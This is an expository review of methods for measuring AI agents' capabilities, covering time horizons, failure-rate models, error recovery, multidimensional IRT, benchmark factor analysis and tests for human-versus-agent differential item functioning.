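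*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests much larger token budgets by comparing longer sessions with repeated independent attempts. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt with odds of 10 to 1, so using ten times as many tokens on separate attempts always brings the same gain on a rating scale like the one used in chess. Four agent systems kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on four benchmarks, but beyond a certain point, extending a session brought a smaller gain than using the same tokens for new attempts.

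Whether one long run works better than several short ones differs between systems. *Infrathon* (2026) gave Astra and Claude the same number of GPU-hours on six optimization tasks, either in one long run or in several short ones. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, and Claude on only three.

Some tasks gain little from a larger budget. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked an agent assigned to train another AI system. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, because the agent kept refining its initial strategy.

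A fixed budget can also make length look like a cause of failure. If a longer task needs more tokens and the budget stays the same, more attempts will hit the limit even when no step is harder. A researcher can check this by varying length and budget separately, as Wang and colleagues did with the number of text-generation steps a circuit had to get right. If a larger budget closes the gap in success rates between short and long tasks, the limit caused it.

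### Ord's half-life

Even with an ample budget, agents might fail more often at longer tasks because there are more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of this idea, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

Let λ be the failure rate per hour of human time. In a short stretch dt, an agent that has made no fatal mistake so far fails with probability λ dt. The chance p of getting through a task of length t then obeys

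dp/dt = −λp, so p = exp(−λt)

The chance reaches one half at h = ln 2 / λ, which is the agent's 50% horizon. Substituting h for λ gives

p = 2^(−t/h)

The agent's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length, as in radioactive decay. This half-life is measured in the time a human would take to do the task, not the time the agent takes. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 4-hour horizon completes 50% of 4-hour tasks, 25% of 8-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 4 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 1.3 hours.

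The formula follows if a task is a chain of subtasks, the agent must pass every one, and failures are independent. How finely the chain is divided doesn't matter, since one 60-minute task and six 10-minute tasks in a row give the same result. Ord took the formula's reasonable fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks work this way and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

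People succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant half-life would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. However, the curve also combined people of different ability, which makes it decline more slowly than any one person's curve.

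### A failure rate that changes with length

If agents failed at a constant rate, as a half-life model assumes, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the 2025 data, Kwa and colleagues had already found it to be between a quarter and a sixth, which means agents failed short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts.

The Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, allows for this with a shape parameter k:

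p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, the curve is the half-life formula. With k below 1, the failure rate starts high and falls as length increases, and with k above 1 it rises. A ratio of a quarter corresponds to a k of about 0.8, and a ratio of a sixth to about 0.6. Hamilton (2026) fitted the curve to METR's data and found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents and about 0.37 for people. Ord then abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was below 1 for every agent.

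The table compares three agents with the same 4-hour horizon.

| | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 1.3 hours | 36 minutes | 1 hour |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

METR's data don't settle the choice between the Weibull and the logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI systems and the logistic for seven others, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. Barry, in work for METR, tested predictions on task families left out of the fitting. The Weibull did about as well as the usual logistic, and a logistic with one slope for all agents did best.

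The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters little at moderate success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, after Barry's correction for noise in the human times, the 50% horizon is 11% shorter with the Weibull than with the logistic, and the two 80% horizons differ by two minutes. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long with the Weibull. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 easy tasks, so nobody yet knows the length of task that agents can complete with near certainty.

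### Why success rates don't reveal the cause

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a value of k below 1 even if an agent's failure rate does not fall as it works through a task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The failure rate is constant within each task. Average success is 73% at 1 hour, 45% at 4 hours and 25% at 16 hours, whereas a single half-life that gave 73% at 1 hour would give less than 1% at 16 hours. The average declines slowly because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy.

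Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao (2026) worked it out in full in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the rate rises, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The falling rate that Hamilton measured is therefore compatible with a constant, rising or falling rate within tasks.

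The number and difficulty of a task's steps are just as hard to recover. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). One that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 10-step task 35% of the time (0.9^10). If both tasks take people five hours, they would appear in METR's data as tasks of the same length with nearly the same success rate, even though the second has far fewer steps and each is much harder. Doubling the number of steps in both tasks wouldn't help distinguish them, because success would fall to 13% and 12%. A researcher would have to test single steps or record where each run first went wrong.

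Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a 1-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a 2-hour task, provided both lengths have the same mix of easy and hard tasks. If the rate rises within tasks, the 2-hour run succeeds less often. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate. The estimates suggested a rising rate for nine of the ten leading agents in the newer dataset, but for none of the ten when only tasks with measured human times were included.

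The method also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data can't test well. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the failure rate will seem to rise within tasks even when it doesn't. Checking the assumption requires putting the same steps in both a shorter and a longer task.

### Lengthening a task while its steps stay the same

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task whose steps are all equally simple. The AI system receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The system needs no plan and no outside knowledge, so any failure is a mistake in carrying out the steps.

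All but the smallest systems were almost perfect on the first step. But the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its tasks once they reached 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have completed at least half of them up to 68 turns. So its accuracy per step fell as the task went on, contrary to the half-life model.

Larger systems completed many more steps before failing, although their accuracy on the first step was hardly better. If accuracy per step stays constant at p, the 50% horizon, meaning the number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing without error, is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon from about 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues conclude that single-step tests can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of tasks that systems can complete grows quickly.

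Systems that reason before answering did far better. In a version with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate were constant, that would mean about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. These systems are old by now, and an agent that can run code could add the numbers with a short program, so the limits are weak evidence about tool-using agents. The experiment still shows that more steps can cause failure even when no step becomes harder.

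Zhao tested directly whether early steps stay equally hard when a task gets longer. Each task was a chain of simple calculations in which every step used the previous result, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, with lengths of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

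A further experiment separated the effect of a longer input from the effect of asking for more results. Giving Qwen3-8B a list of numbers for 48 steps but asking for only 24 results lowered its score by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 results lowered it by another 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop therefore came from the longer input, whereas for gpt-oss-20b, asking for more results also lowered the score. Both are small systems working without tools, and it is unknown whether real eight-hour tasks also start with longer or more demanding material.

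### Errors that build on earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues considered whether accuracy declined because of the length of the system's history or the mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, they replaced the system's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though the largest systems stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, including in larger systems, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This effect disappeared in Qwen3 systems trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

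Self-conditioning differs from carrying a wrong result forward. This experiment counted a step as correct if the system added the right number, even to a wrong total. When a single mistake ruins a task, self-conditioning can't lower the success rate, because the task has already failed before that mistake can lead to others. It does harm when mistakes are repairable, because it gives the agent more of them to repair.

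In realistic work, agents seem to fail more often by carrying wrong results forward than by forgetting earlier information. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested systems on long data analyses and found that errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common such error was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong intermediate result. In a simpler setting, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly found that inserting extra text disturbed a counter the system wrote down at every step far more than it disturbed the work within each step.

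Restarting from a correct intermediate result can undo much of the effect of length. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the right starting value, its failure rate fell back to that of a short task. In practice, this works only if someone knows the starting value is right.

### Agents that notice and repair mistakes

The half-life model treats the first mistake as fatal, but an agent can often correct one. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 37% if it repairs none of its mistakes, 61% if it repairs half of them in time, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Repairing half of the mistakes raises success as much as making half as many, and doubles the horizon.

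*BioAgent* (2026) measured the effect of recovery procedures on agents running laboratory protocols. With the procedures, 30 of 40 runs completed the first 24 steps of a protocol, compared with 20 without them. If the failure rate per step is constant, the procedures would lengthen the 50% horizon from 24 steps to about 58.

Repairing only some mistakes may not be enough to complete a task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs in which agents made errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. These figures don't show how much the repairs helped, because errors on easier tasks are probably also easier to fix. Still, the low rate after partial recovery fits the idea that one remaining error often causes failure.

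An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when the environment reported an error, but they overlooked details and left out final steps when nothing prompted them.

Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they varied the feedback agents received on circuit design tasks while keeping the tasks the same. A circuit can store a wrong value in one step and produce the first wrong output several steps later. When tests showed agents where the first wrong stored value was, the share of acceptable designs was 25 to 47 percentage points higher than when tests reported only wrong outputs. The improvement appeared in all 12 combinations of agent and task. Warning agents that some stored value was wrong, without giving its location, helped less. The agents were recent, including Claude Fable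 5.1, but they still missed errors that the tests didn't reveal. Of 69 accepted designs, 45 failed when tested with new inputs and conditions.

Feedback and retries also change what success on a long task demonstrates. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) simulated a program that guesses at each operation and records which guesses have failed. With eight errors allowed, it completed 6.5% of the tasks, and with 56 it completed all of them, despite having no understanding of the work. An exact method needed eight calls per task, while the guesser needed about 28 on average. If a benchmark allows many retries and reports only final success, both methods can get the same score.

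## Tasks that draw on several abilities

An agent that writes excellent code can still be poor at using a graphical interface. The statistical models described so far, including Nguyen and Fithian's, use a single ability to summarize an agent's chances of success. Multidimensional IRT gives each agent several abilities and lets tasks draw on them in different proportions.

### Two ways of combining abilities

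Suppose an agent has to read figures from a picture of a chart and write a program that analyses them. The task requires vision, θ₁, and programming, θ₂. In the compensatory model, strength in one ability offsets weakness in the other:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

The discriminations a₁ and a₂ set how strongly the task draws on each ability, and d is its overall difficulty. In the noncompensatory model, the agent needs both abilities, and each has its own difficulty:

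P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a₂(θ₂ − b₂)))

The table applies both formulas to the chart task, with discriminations of 1 and difficulties of 0.

| Vision | Programming | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| −1 | 3 | 88% | 26% |
| −1 | 5 | 98% | 27% |

The first two agents do equally well under the compensatory formula, because their abilities have the same sum. Under the noncompensatory formula, the second agent does half as well as the first. Becoming a much better programmer hardly helps it, because its success rate can't exceed 27% until its vision improves.

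Which formula fits depends on the task. The compensatory formula fits if the chart is on a web page whose code contains the figures, because a good programmer can extract them without looking at the picture. If the picture is the only source, programming skill can't make up for poor vision, so the noncompensatory formula fits. That formula resembles Ord's chain of subtasks, except that the subtasks require different abilities.

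The compensatory model also does not determine what each ability represents. The second agent in the table has a vision ability of −1 and a programming ability of 3. An analyst could instead describe it by the sum of the two, which is 2, and by programming minus vision, which is 4. With suitably adjusted discriminations, the predictions would be identical. To interpret the abilities, the analyst needs outside information, such as a set of tasks that clearly require vision and no programming.

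### Predicting difficulty from features of a task

Tasks can be hard for several reasons even if agents differ in only one ability. The linear logistic test model, an extension of IRT, describes this case by treating difficulty as a weighted sum of task features:

b = w₀ + w₁ log₂ t + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + e

Human time t is now one feature among several. The other features, x₂, x₃ and so on, can be ratings or yes-or-no properties, and the analyst estimates their weights from agents' results. The term e is the difficulty that the features do not explain, and the strictest version of the model sets it to zero. Suppose each doubling of human time adds 0.6 units of difficulty, and having no way to check the answer adds 1.2. A one-hour task without a check is then as hard as a four-hour task with one.

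METR has tested a set of such features. Kwa and colleagues had two contractors and a researcher label the HCAST tasks and machine learning research problems for 16 properties that make real work "messy". These properties include a limited resource that the agent can use up, mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent works, and no provided way to check an answer. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

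On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8% beyond what the task's length predicted. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in this gap between actual and predicted success. At METR's average slope, doubling a task's length lowers a 50% success rate by about 15 percentage points. If the 8% also means percentage points, one point of messiness lowers success about as much as making the task 50% longer.

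The estimate could be too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues chose properties that they expected to cause trouble for the agents of the time, so the effect may be smaller for other agents. The 2026 search for such properties with newer agents found almost nothing, so messiness may also matter less now. But messier tasks also tended to be longer, and Kwa and colleagues compared messiness only with what length had failed to predict. They therefore attributed any shared effect to length. If messiness and the logarithm of human time were correlated at 0.5, this procedure would understate the effect of messiness at a fixed length by roughly a quarter.

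A feature of a task can also affect people and agents differently. Kwa and colleagues changed a task that requires finding a fact in a folder of documents by giving the files and folders meaningless names and no longer naming the document in the question. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of an agent running OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question included the phrase "AR report", and the agent often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. With the vaguer question, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows why analysts can't assume that whatever slows people down makes a task harder for agents.

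Messiness lowers agents' success rates, but this does not show that agents have a separate ability to handle it. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier ones. A single ability combined with a fixed penalty for messiness could produce the same pattern.

The same caution applies to the correlations between agents. Kwa and colleagues found that the success rates of two agents across tasks had an average correlation of 0.73, or 0.40 after adjusting for task length. Agents therefore tend to do worse than length predicts on the same tasks. A model with a single ability also predicts this if some two-hour tasks are harder than others. Evidence for a second ability would have to come from agents that differ in which tasks are hard for them, in a consistent way across many tasks.

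### Horizons in other kinds of work

One way to look for such disagreement is to compare different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
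| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

When METR had results for separate tasks or groups of tasks, it estimated each agent's horizon and slope as usual. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average in its own suite, and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

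This assumption can cause large errors when a score is far from 50%, but it matters less when the score is close. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2025 that the best system scored 42.5% on OSWorld, a test of computer use whose tasks took people a median of 112 seconds. If every task took 112 seconds, the horizon would be about 80 seconds with a slope of 0.6 and about 50 seconds with a slope of 0.25. Both are far from the horizons for software. The figures are old, but Thomas Kwa of METR still cited the gap in 2026 and attributed it partly to agents' poor perception. Of the failures that OSWorld's designers examined, 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. These problems may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the code of the web pages.

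A single ability could explain even a gap this large, without a separate ability for computer use. Computer-use tasks may be harder for agents than software tasks of the same length, as if they had a large fixed penalty in the feature model. In that case, computer-use horizons would grow at the same rate as software horizons but lag behind them. METR found roughly this pattern, with a lag of about two years. At a doubling time of four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which is well within the reported range. To show that there are two abilities, researchers would need agents whose computer-use horizons are unusually long or short for their software horizons.

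In some fields, length predicts difficulty only weakly or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR rejected this number because answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps. On another video benchmark, even the length of the relevant scenes had little or no relation to success. METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for most systems, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

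Conversely, length can be closely related to difficulty without being its main cause. On LiveCodeBench's programming contest questions, success fell unusually steeply as human time rose. METR suspects that the longer questions are also harder in other ways. If so, the slope for length includes the effects of other things that tend to come with length, and it would give wrong predictions for questions that are merely long.

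An AI system's time horizon on one kind of task can be a very misleading guide to its ability on others. According to Epoch AI, the economist Tamay Besiroglu calculated that METR's method would have given chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The calculation relied on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but whatever the exact horizon, those programs could do nothing except play chess.

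### Rating tasks on many demands

Comparing whole benchmarks is a crude way to separate abilities, because most benchmarks mix several. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates individual questions on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are kinds of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and its "volume", the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Ratings run from 0 to 5 or more, and each level has a description and three examples.

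Volume separates length from difficulty directly. Ten simple additions get a higher volume rating than one, but the same rating for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings of five people. Fifteen AI systems then answered the questions, and Zhou and colleagues estimated each system's abilities one demand at a time:

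1. Keep only questions on which no other demand has a higher rating than the chosen one.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers at each level of the chosen demand.
3. Fit a logistic curve and find the level at which the system has an even chance of success.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions. Unlike an IRT estimate, this number does not depend on which other systems took the test. Larger systems did better mainly on knowledge, while systems trained to reason at length did better on logic, mathematics and, less predictably, questions about other people's minds.

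The ratings also predict success on individual questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each system to forecast its results from the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing correctly. They scored the forecasts by how often a question the system got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the full text of the questions matched the ratings on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones.

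This is good evidence that a few understandable features carry much of the information about difficulty. It is weaker evidence for 18 separate abilities, because six of the ratings predicted almost as well as the full set. Many demands also rise together. When a question is rated 4 for both volume and logic, a failure lowers both ability estimates, even if only one demand caused the failure.

Zhou and colleagues published a version of the work in *Nature* in 2026. In an accompanying essay, the ADeLe Team, named after their set of rated questions, describes METR's horizon as very similar to volume. The team agrees that volume predicts success well, but considers any single dimension too limited to explain or predict what AI systems can do. Only about 1,000 of the 16,108 questions qualify for the volume curves in the essay's plots, so the estimates for length rely on a small part of the data.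 The questions are also text to be answered without tools, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

Other researchers have reused the approach. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 rated demands to choose smaller sets of test questions. Applying the ratings to METR's tasks would be more useful for separating length from difficulty, because those tasks come with measured human completion times and results from agents that use tools.

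### The case for a single ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, gives each AI system a single number. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark to predict a system's score from its index value. A system that is better at mathematics should therefore also be better at programming, science and everything else the index covers.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). If mathematics and programming were largely separate abilities, the difference should be much bigger.

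Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between tests, gives the same result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 AI systems on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied twelve benchmarks, including four that imitate paid work or tool use. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Both studies also compared their factors with those that appear by chance in random data, and in each study only one factor was large enough to keep.

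A single number also predicts how systems score on benchmarks left out of it. When Zhu left out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn, the average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation between systems. Anyone adding a second ability to a model of time horizons therefore has to show that it predicts something the first one misses. With only a few dozen agents, a more flexible model could easily fit noise.

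### What the correlations leave open

AI systems have improved at almost everything over time, which makes their abilities look more closely related than they are. Suppose release date accounts for three quarters of the variation in each of two abilities, and the rest is unrelated. The two abilities then have a correlation of 0.75 across all systems, but zero among systems released at the same time. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period have higher correlations for this reason, and gives METR's time horizons as an example.

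Zhu tested how much shared progress over time matters by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true share may not have fallen. After the adjustment, still only one factor passed the comparison with random data. Shared progress is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

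The size of AI systems has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in one leaderboard of language models appeared to mostly reflect their size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which influence the scores. This model had no dominant factor and fitted the results better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a model based on scaling laws.

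Small samples also make a second ability hard to detect. Only 96 entries in Zhu's data had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and some were the same AI system with different reasoning settings. After the adjustment for release date, a second factor had to account for as much variation as 1.57 benchmarks to pass the test, so an ability that only one benchmark requires could not pass. Zhu's prediction test was more sensitive. Using three factors instead of a simple average raised the explained variation on the economic benchmarks from 77% to 81%. But the three factors did better only with linear methods. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

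Systems from one developer are not independent evidence either, because they often share training data and methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a borderline second component among benchmark scores, which it named after Anthropic's Claude systems. Systems that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. These abilities may tend to develop separately, or one company may have prioritized agentic work. Adding ten more Claude systems would make the component look more certain but wouldn't help decide between these explanations.

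Factor analysis can detect only abilities in which the tested systems differ. The ADeLe Team points out that an ability that every system has, or that every system lacks, doesn't affect the correlations. This may be why earlier studies, which used different systems and benchmarks, found different numbers of factors, from one to three. If every current agent lacked some ability that month-long projects require, the first factor could still explain most of the variation between agents.

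Correlations between benchmarks also don't show how well one ability predicts success on a single task. Suppose any two questions have a correlation of only 0.1 across AI systems. Two tests with 100 such questions each would still have a correlation of 0.92, because the differences specific to each question average out. An index based on whole benchmarks can therefore rank AI systems accurately even when it poorly predicts whether a particular agent will complete a particular task.

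Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks sped up around the arrival of systems trained to reason. Progress on WeirdML, which allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no such change. This suggests that the new training methods improved some abilities more than others. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before the other measures sped up, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

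### When a second demand rises with length

More agents and better statistics can't separate two abilities if the tasks always require them in the same proportion. Suppose that success depends on coding and planning, and that longer tasks demand more of both. Let L be the level of each demand in a task. The compensatory formula, with discriminations of 1, becomes:

log-odds of success = (coding − L) + (planning − L) = (coding + planning) − 2L

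The chance of success depends only on the sum of the two abilities, so an agent with a coding ability of 3 and a planning ability of 1 has the same chance at every task length as an agent with 1 and 3, or with 2 and 2. To an analyst, there would appear to be a single ability, with success declining smoothly as tasks get longer.

The noncompensatory formula gives the balanced agent a different success rate from the other two agents, but it gives those two the same rate, because multiplying the chance of coding well enough by the chance of planning well enough gives the same product in either order. At L = 1, both succeed 44% of the time.

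Task features cause a similar problem. If every doubling of human time also adds one point of messiness, the analyst can estimate only their combined effect on difficulty. If the two usually rise together, the analyst can estimate their separate effects but needs more tasks, about five times as many at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, and about fifty times as many at 0.99. METR's suite has few short, messy tasks, so it is poorly suited to separating the two.

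The two agents have exactly the same time horizon on the original tasks, but they can perform differently on work with a different mix of demands. Suppose a long but routine programming job has a coding demand of 3 and a planning demand of 0. Under the noncompensatory formula, the agent that is better at coding completes the job 37% of the time, and the agent that is better at planning completes it 11% of the time.

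## Testing whether a task is harder for agents than for equally able humans

People and agents can differ in their mix of abilities, so a task that requires good vision may be harder for an agent than for a person who does equally well on other tasks. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), where an "item" is a question or task in a test. They usually look for exam questions that disadvantage pupils of one sex or language background, but the same methods can compare agents with humans.

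A task shows DIF if, at some level of ability θ, humans and agents have different chances of completing it:

P(success | θ, human) ≠ P(success | θ, agent)

A lower success rate for agents does not show DIF, because agents may be less able. Suppose the Rasch model holds, with an average ability of 1 for humans and 0 for agents. On a task with a difficulty of 0, the average human succeeds 73% of the time and the average agent 50%. But humans with an ability of 0 also succeed 50% of the time, so the task has no DIF. If agents with an ability of 0 succeeded only 27% of the time, the task would be one unit harder for agents than for equally able humans.

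A task can also be unusually hard for its length without showing DIF. For example, a differential equation might take only minutes to solve, yet few people can solve it. Such a task might lie far above Nguyen and Fithian's conversion curve, which relates agent difficulty to human time, but it would have no DIF if people and agents of the same ability found it equally hard. Checking this requires data on whether people succeeded as well as how long they took.

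### Human and agent difficulty in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* compares difficulty for humans and agents on 108 computer tasks, using annotators' time estimates as a proxy for human difficulty. It classes a task as easy for humans if the estimate is less than half an hour and hard if it is more than two hours. A task is classed as hard for agents if five AI systems earned less than 30% of the points on average, and easy if they earned more than 70%.

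| Human time | Number of tasks | Share that is hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 76.3% |

The designers give only percentages, which imply the task counts in the table. Only one of the nine tasks in the easy group was easy for agents. With so few tasks, a 95% interval for the share that is hard for agents runs from 19% to 73%, so the true share could be as high as it is among the medium tasks.

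Agents' step counts followed human time. The share of tasks on which agents took 301 to 450 steps on average rose from 18.9% among the easy tasks to 42.9% among the hard ones. Agents finished within 150 steps on 20.8% of the easy tasks and on none of the hard ones. (These percentages do not fit a group of nine tasks, so the designers probably grouped the tasks differently here.)

One of the designers' examples of the mismatch is a pop-up that moves around a travel booking page. A person closes it easily, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. This is a plausible case of DIF, but the comparison cannot confirm it without human success rates and without matching agents to people of similar ability. If agents were worse than people at every computer task, many short tasks would be hard for them even without DIF.

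### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform if the gap between the groups' log-odds of success is the same at every ability level. In the two-parameter model, this happens when a task has a higher difficulty for one group but the same discrimination for both. If the discriminations differ, the gap changes with ability, and the DIF is non-uniform.

In this example, the task has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 for humans. For agents, either the difficulty rises to 1 or the discrimination falls to 0.5.

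| Ability | Humans | Agents, higher difficulty | Agents, lower discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |

If a task has lower discrimination for agents than for humans, weak agents do better on it than equally able people, and strong agents do worse. This could happen if weak agents sometimes remember the solution from their training data, while even strong agents sometimes misread an instruction that people understand. The two differences can cancel out, so an analyst who looked only at the average gap might find no difference.

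### Three tests for DIF

#### Mantel–Haenszel

The Mantel–Haenszel test compares humans and agents who have similar scores on the other tasks. The analyst sorts respondents into score bands, calculates an odds ratio in each and pools the results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula:

α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

In band k, Aₖ humans succeed and Bₖ fail, Cₖ agents succeed and Dₖ fail, and Nₖ is the total number of respondents.

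Suppose 50 humans and 50 agents are in the same band, and 40 of the humans and 25 of the agents complete the task. The humans' odds of success are 40 to 10, or 4, and the agents' odds are 25 to 25, or 1, so the odds ratio is 4. The table adds a second band with the same odds ratio.

| Score on other tasks | Humans who succeed | Agents who succeed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 4 |
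| Low | 50 of 150 (33%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4 |
| Everyone, without matching | 90 of 200 (45%) | 26 of 59 (44%) | 1.04 |

The agents do worse on this task than their ability predicts, because they succeed only as often as the humans even though most of the agents are in the high-ability band and most of the humans are in the low one. Without matching on ability, the task looks equally hard for both groups.

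The testing industry often reports DIF on a delta scale, which multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. An odds ratio of 4 becomes −3.26, and the negative sign means the task is harder for agents. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) follows guidelines from ETS, a US testing organisation. It treats a difference as negligible if the odds differ by less than a factor of 1.5 and as large if they differ by a factor of 2 or more. A factor of 2 is 1.63 points on the delta scale, so the difference in the example is twice the threshold for a large difference.

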